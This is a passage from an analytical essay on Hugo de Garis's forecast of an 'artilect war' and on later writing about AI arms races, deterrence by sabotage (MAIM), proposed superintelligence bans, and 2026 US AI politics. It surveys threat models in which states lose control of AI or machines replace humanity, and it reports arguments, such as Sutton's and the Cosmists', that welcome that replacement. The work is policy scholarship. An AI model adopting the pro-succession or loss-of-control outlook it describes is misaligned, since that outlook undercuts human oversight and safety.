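The objection that made de Garis think hardest came from a reader who doubted that there would be time for a war. If machines improve exponentially, the reader argued, everyone will find out whether they are hostile before Cosmists and Terrans have finished arguing. De Garis called the period between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and their explosive growth the "climbing time", and conceded that if it lasted less than about five years there would probably be no artilect war. He expected it to last at least ten years, and probably decades, because engineers would have to copy the brain, which neuroscientists would decipher only piece by piece. That was a reasonable guess in 2001, but engineers have since built very capable AI without first working out how the brain does the same things, so his main reason for expecting a slow climb no longer holds.

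Other readers told him that people and machines would simply merge. The best-known holder of this view is the inventor Kurzweil, who expects people to copy their minds into machines. He and de Garis took opposite sides in the BBC programme *Human V2.0*, with Kurzweil as the optimist. De Garis's reply that people would convert at different rates works well against the claim that everyone will merge, but less well against the more modest claim that so many will merge that the rest lose the power or the will to fight. De Garis found that possibility "harder to judge" and allowed that billions might try merging.

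De Garis also acknowledged that the outcome could be peaceful. In the manuscript, he calls it plausible that artilects would ignore people and leave the planet, and he says that Cosmists escaping to build artilects that then depart "might just be" what happens. He counters that Terran leaders would never accept the risk. Even so, if he finds such outcomes plausible, he should not also call a major war "almost certain", as he does in his first chapter.

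Some critics thought the subject belonged in science fiction. One correspondent compared de Garis's forecast to the *Terminator* films and said it did not deserve serious discussion. The roboticist Chris Malcolm (2000), in *Why robots won't rule the world*, called the idea that machines will replace people as the dominant form of life "silly", and was surprised that so many educated people believed it. He was attacking a widely publicised idea, and de Garis's forecast was only one version of it. Even if Malcolm was right that artilects would never take over, people who expected them to might still fight.

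Kevin Warwick was probably endorsing de Garis's warning when he used the phrase "hellish nightmare", although it sounds like another dismissal. According to a footnote in the encyclopedia article *Hugo de Garis*, the phrase comes from the back cover of the 2005 book, and publishers use back covers to recommend their books. Warwick had also predicted rule by machines himself.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, took the ideas seriously as a form of belief. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he argues that Moravec, Kurzweil and others repeat the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In that pattern, the body holds people back until history reaches a sudden change, after which they live forever in a better world. In the AI version, machines do the work of God. Geraci counts de Garis among the writers who support this apocalyptic view.

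De Garis would hardly have denied the religious part, since he calls Cosmism a "scientist's religion" and says its followers will feel they are building gods. The promise of salvation fits him less well. He thinks many people will have their brains copied to live forever, but his Cosmists accept that humanity may get nothing from the artilects except extinction. In the ancient texts God defeats evil, whereas de Garis gives both armies a moral case and expects most of the people in between to die. Geraci wants readers to recognise the religious pattern when they decide what research to fund, but he does not claim that it makes the forecasts false.

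### His standing by 2012

De Garis had a reputation among AI researchers as an eccentric. In *Hugo de Garis*, a profile written when de Garis was 54, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls a colleague asking whether de Garis was "truly insane or not". Goertzel called him a "visionary pessimist". The two later edited a journal's special issue on artificial brains.

In *Hugo de Garis on AI*, an interview for a website about the singularity, Danaylov (2012) introduced de Garis as best known for his "doomsday book". De Garis had by then retired and was posting lectures on advanced mathematics and physics online. He was also advising on a Hollywood film about species dominance, and believed the subject would be mainstream by 2014. In 2001 he had bet that the subject would be on everyone's mind within a few years.

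De Garis was never as widely read as Moravec or Kurzweil. When Geraci surveyed robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one book of the kind he was studying, and Moravec and Kurzweil were by far the most popular authors. Histories of AI risk mostly leave de Garis out. Muehlhauser's timeline stops in 1993, before de Garis had published the first-strike argument or his estimate of deaths, but the short history in *TASRA* has no such cutoff and still omits him. Geraci includes him for his ideas about godlike machines but does not discuss the artilect war.

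## AI arms races and governance, 2013 to 2026: what later writers share and reject

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) cite de Garis's 2005 book on several points in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. They list de Garis among the many writers who think AGI could threaten human survival. They also cite him, alongside Cade and others, for the view that limits on research might tempt some country to develop AGI faster, because the first to build it would gain so much.

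They question two of his other claims. They report his suggestion that the loss of one planet's inhabitants might not matter on a cosmic scale, and that more intelligent machines would be an improvement. In reply they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that a civilisation of highly intelligent beings might not be conscious, and might have no use for love, humour or play. This is a good answer to the value de Garis places on artilects. They are also less sure than he was that adding a computer to a brain would leave nothing human, because an extension that copied the brain's own architecture and merged with it gradually might preserve a person's values.

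Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey mentions the artilect war in one sentence, in a passage on outlawing AGI. They compare it to an argument by George Annas and colleagues, who wanted to ban the genetic engineering of humans because they expected it to end in war between modified and unmodified people. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that the same reasoning could apply to AGI. But in de Garis's scenario the two sides fight over the ban itself, so his forecast is at least as much a reason to be wary of a ban as a reason to impose one. Sotala and Yampolskiy do not discuss how likely the war is. They reject giving up AGI altogether, since nobody has ever permanently abandoned such a general technology, but they support regulation because they consider an AGI arms race one of the worst possible scenarios.

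### A race that every side wants to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a mathematical model of an AI arms race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their short reference list goes back to Good's 1965 paper but does not include de Garis.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI fails, there is a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". At enmity 0 a team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

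Suppose that two teams know each other's ability and one leads by 0.2. At an enmity of 0.4, the leader will choose a safety level of 0.5. To overtake, the other team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which gives it slightly less than a 30 per cent chance of a success worth 1. If it holds back, the leader has a 50 per cent chance of a success that the other team values at 0.6, for an expected value of 0.3, so the other team gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were more careful and chose 0.6, the other team could overtake with a safety level just under 0.4, and its expected value would be almost 0.4, compared with 0.36 from holding back.

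The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Raising the enmity to 1 lowers the safety level to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster to 80 per cent, even though the teams' abilities have not changed.

More surprisingly, the race can become more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's abilities. For two teams at enmity 1, with abilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give an average chance of disaster of 67 per cent if everyone knows everyone's ability, and 50 per cent if nobody knows even their own. With five teams, the figures are 83 and 80 per cent. These numbers depend on very simple assumptions and are useful mainly for showing which changes raise the risk.

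Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race can describe competition to build de Garis's soldier robots, but not his war between Terrans and Cosmists. Every team in the model wants a working AI and wants to avoid a disaster. Terrans would not enter the race but would want to remove the other teams, which the model does not allow. Cosmists also fit badly, because people content to see artilects replace humanity have little reason to give up speed for safety, even without a rival. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but leave them out of the analysis.

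This difference affects which remedies would work. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams, so that each side minds less if a rival wins. This could ease tensions between two governments that both want advanced AI. It would do much less to reassure Terrans, who oppose building it, because the merged team would still be doing so.

### Who would use force

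Racing governments might also attack each other's projects. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the economist James Miller's argument that a country losing the AGI race might launch a nuclear first strike, even if retaliation would kill most of its people. Such a country would be trying to build AGI first, unlike de Garis's Terrans, who attack to stop anyone from building it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a more limited use of force, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect great powers to threaten any rival project that seems close to producing a superintelligence. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, states would launch cyberattacks on foreign data centres and might even bomb the computing and energy infrastructure that AI training needs.

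*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains why states might strike first to stop a rival from building superintelligence. A state with the only superintelligence might develop weapons that made its rivals' nuclear deterrents useless, and no promise of peaceful intentions would reassure them. It might also lose control of its machines, which would endanger even its allies. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most plausible route to either outcome is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They do not mention de Garis, but they share his reasoning that a threatened state has to act before the machine exists. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on striking first, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

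De Garis's Terrans kill millions of Cosmists, whereas MAIM targets equipment. The most advanced AI currently depends on data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that their owners cannot easily put them underground. A saboteur who can stop a project by wrecking its computers does not need to kill the people behind it. De Garis assumed that small groups could build artilects in hiding, and if AI ever needs far less hardware, his scenario of mass killing will become more plausible.

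Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is also a possible answer to de Garis's argument that a ban needs a world state. Each great power would enforce the limit on the others because it feared them, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threats of sabotage would lead to inspections and enforceable agreements.

Critics at the research organisation RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that stops its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal its intentions and let others consider "sober next steps". This works only if those steps would hurt the state more than losing its project, which probably means military escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage,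 only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, and the result would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Such a war could be as deadly as the one de Garis predicted, but the states would fight it mostly out of fear of each other.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are closer to the Terrans. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They want a treaty that bans its development and puts large collections of AI chips under international monitoring. Members would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules, even in a country that had not signed, but only after open warnings. Yudkowsky and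 Soares object to building superintelligence before people know how to do it safely, whereas a strict Terran would object at any time.

| Who would use force | Against whom | Why |
|---|---|---|
| De Garis's Terrans | Cosmists and Cyborgists | To stop artilects from ever existing |
| Miller's losing country | The country about to win the race | To build AGI first |
| Great powers, according to Hendrycks and colleagues | A rival's AI project | To avoid domination or a loss of control |
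| Treaty members, according to Yudkowsky and Soares | Any data centre that breaks the ban | To prevent human extinction |

### Present-day Cosmists

Only de Garis's Terrans, among the parties in the table, need an enemy who wants machines to replace humanity. A few prominent people do welcome that prospect. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on training machines by reward, has argued for accepting "AI succession". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to think it inevitable: nobody can speak or decide for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. He thinks people could choose to see the machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

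Sutton's point about the lack of a common authority is much like de Garis's argument about a world state. Sutton's attitude is closer to Moravec's, because he regards the machines as descendants. He argues that succession is coming and that people should prepare for it, but unlike de Garis's Cosmists, he does not propose to fight for it.

Eric Dietrich, a philosopher whom Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss alongside de Garis, goes further than Sutton. He argues that humans have evolved to abuse and oppress one another, so their extinction would not matter if the machines kept only humanity's good side. His conclusion is close to Cosmism, but he wants machines that behave better than people, while de Garis was impressed by how much more they could think.

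In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) provide some evidence on whether values of this kind explain the public argument. They used language models to split what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into separate premises. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They also compared 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments by different speakers, 82 per cent of which had contradictory conclusions. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about what causes what.

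In one example, they compare Yampolskiy with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects defences to keep pace with threats, for instance through personal AI assistants that block manipulation by other AIs. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a system that rewrites itself. Podcast guests are hardly a representative sample, and the models had to infer the more than 40 per cent of value judgements that speakers left unstated. Still, the result suggests that most of the optimists want the machines because they expect people to survive them, and that de Garis was therefore wrong about what mainly divides the two sides.

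This makes a settlement easier to imagine, because evidence can change forecasts more readily than values. But it does not remove the motive for war, because Terrans who were certain that a machine would kill everyone would have as much reason to stop an optimist from switching it on as to stop a Cosmist.

### Conflict before the machines arrive

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, discusses the idea that people might fight before the machines exist. He cites de Garis's 2005 book once, alongside Butler and Yampolskiy, as an account of a backlash or conflict strong enough to halt or fragment AI progress. He complains that such accounts generally fail to connect the conflict to the wider state of society.

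Jedlička's main criticism is of "gradual disempowerment" scenarios, in which people lose control a little at a time. Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption could build up until society collapses. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence as machines take over their roles in the economy, culture and government. Jedlička objects that in both accounts every feedback loop makes matters worse and hardly anyone fights back. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He also expects countries to differ. For example, the European Union's social protections might soften the loss of jobs, and the Chinese Communist Party could control how fast AI spreads.

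Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in social life caused by the expectation that a technological singularity is near. The idea rests on beliefs changing events, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Such a belief about AI, if widespread, might instead provoke a reaction that prevents the expected event. The reaction counts only if it is strong enough to redirect the technology, so protest or slow regulation is not enough. De Garis's war would qualify, but so could a peaceful ban. Jedlička also allows that governments might suppress the revolt and leave the AI companies stronger.

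He imagines two opposing groups. "AI-loyalists" depend on the AI industry for their living, and include its workers, suppliers and service firms as well as its owners. "Anti-AI radicals" have lost jobs or control over their lives. Relationships with machines could deepen the division, since people who form close bonds with them, perhaps from childhood, may defend them, while others may rebel against machines that seem to restrict their freedom.

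The threat to jobs is a better explanation than de Garis's for why large numbers of people would take sides, since most will want to protect their jobs long before they form an opinion on the cosmic value of artilects. A conflict over jobs would also be easier to settle. Jedlička notes that governments could reduce the anger by redistributing income or protecting certain jobs, but neither would satisfy Terrans who feared extinction.

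Jedlička's complaint about missing social analysis is mostly fair to de Garis, who expected industry to resist a ban but never explained how the Terrans would organise or win over an army. But the machine-breakers Jedlička cites did not stop mechanisation, so they are evidence that people will resist, but not that resistance will work. He also gives no clear threshold for a social singularity, which makes it hard to say whether one has begun. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces equipped with AI to prevent a revolution. If they are right, resistance has to come early to have any chance. De Garis argues for a first strike on the same grounds, though here the conflict is within a single country.

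### The politics of 2026

By the time Jedlička's paper appeared, some of the people building AI were asking governments to help slow it down. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he outlined legislation for the leading laboratories. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and on-site evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

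De Garis anticipated this mixture of ambition and alarm, since he too had warned the public about machines he was helping to build. He did not foresee builders asking for legal controls on themselves. His Cosmists resist restrictions and eventually go into hiding. The opposition to Amodei's plan does not sound Cosmist either. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that the presidential adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to their own advantage.

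The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much closer to what the Terrans want. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. Reason (November 2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. De Garis was right that politicians would propose a ban before the machines existed. He expected the subject to be mainstream by 2014, which was too early, and AI has since advanced too fast for the slow build-up to war he described.

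Public opinion fits his later forecast, that fear would turn most people into Terrans, better than the even split he found at his lectures. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64 per cent held that view, including majorities of both parties, which gives some support to his claim that the question would cut across older political divisions. But neither figure measures support for a permanent ban or for a war to enforce one.

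Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to deter nearly the same activity with threats of sabotage. An American law would not bind laboratories in other countries, which was de Garis's reason in 1990 for expecting bans to fail. The United States would then have to persuade other governments to stop or try to force them, and it would have more reason to use force than a country still hoping to win the race. De Garis's war could not begin until a major power gave up building such machines, and none had done so by December 2026.
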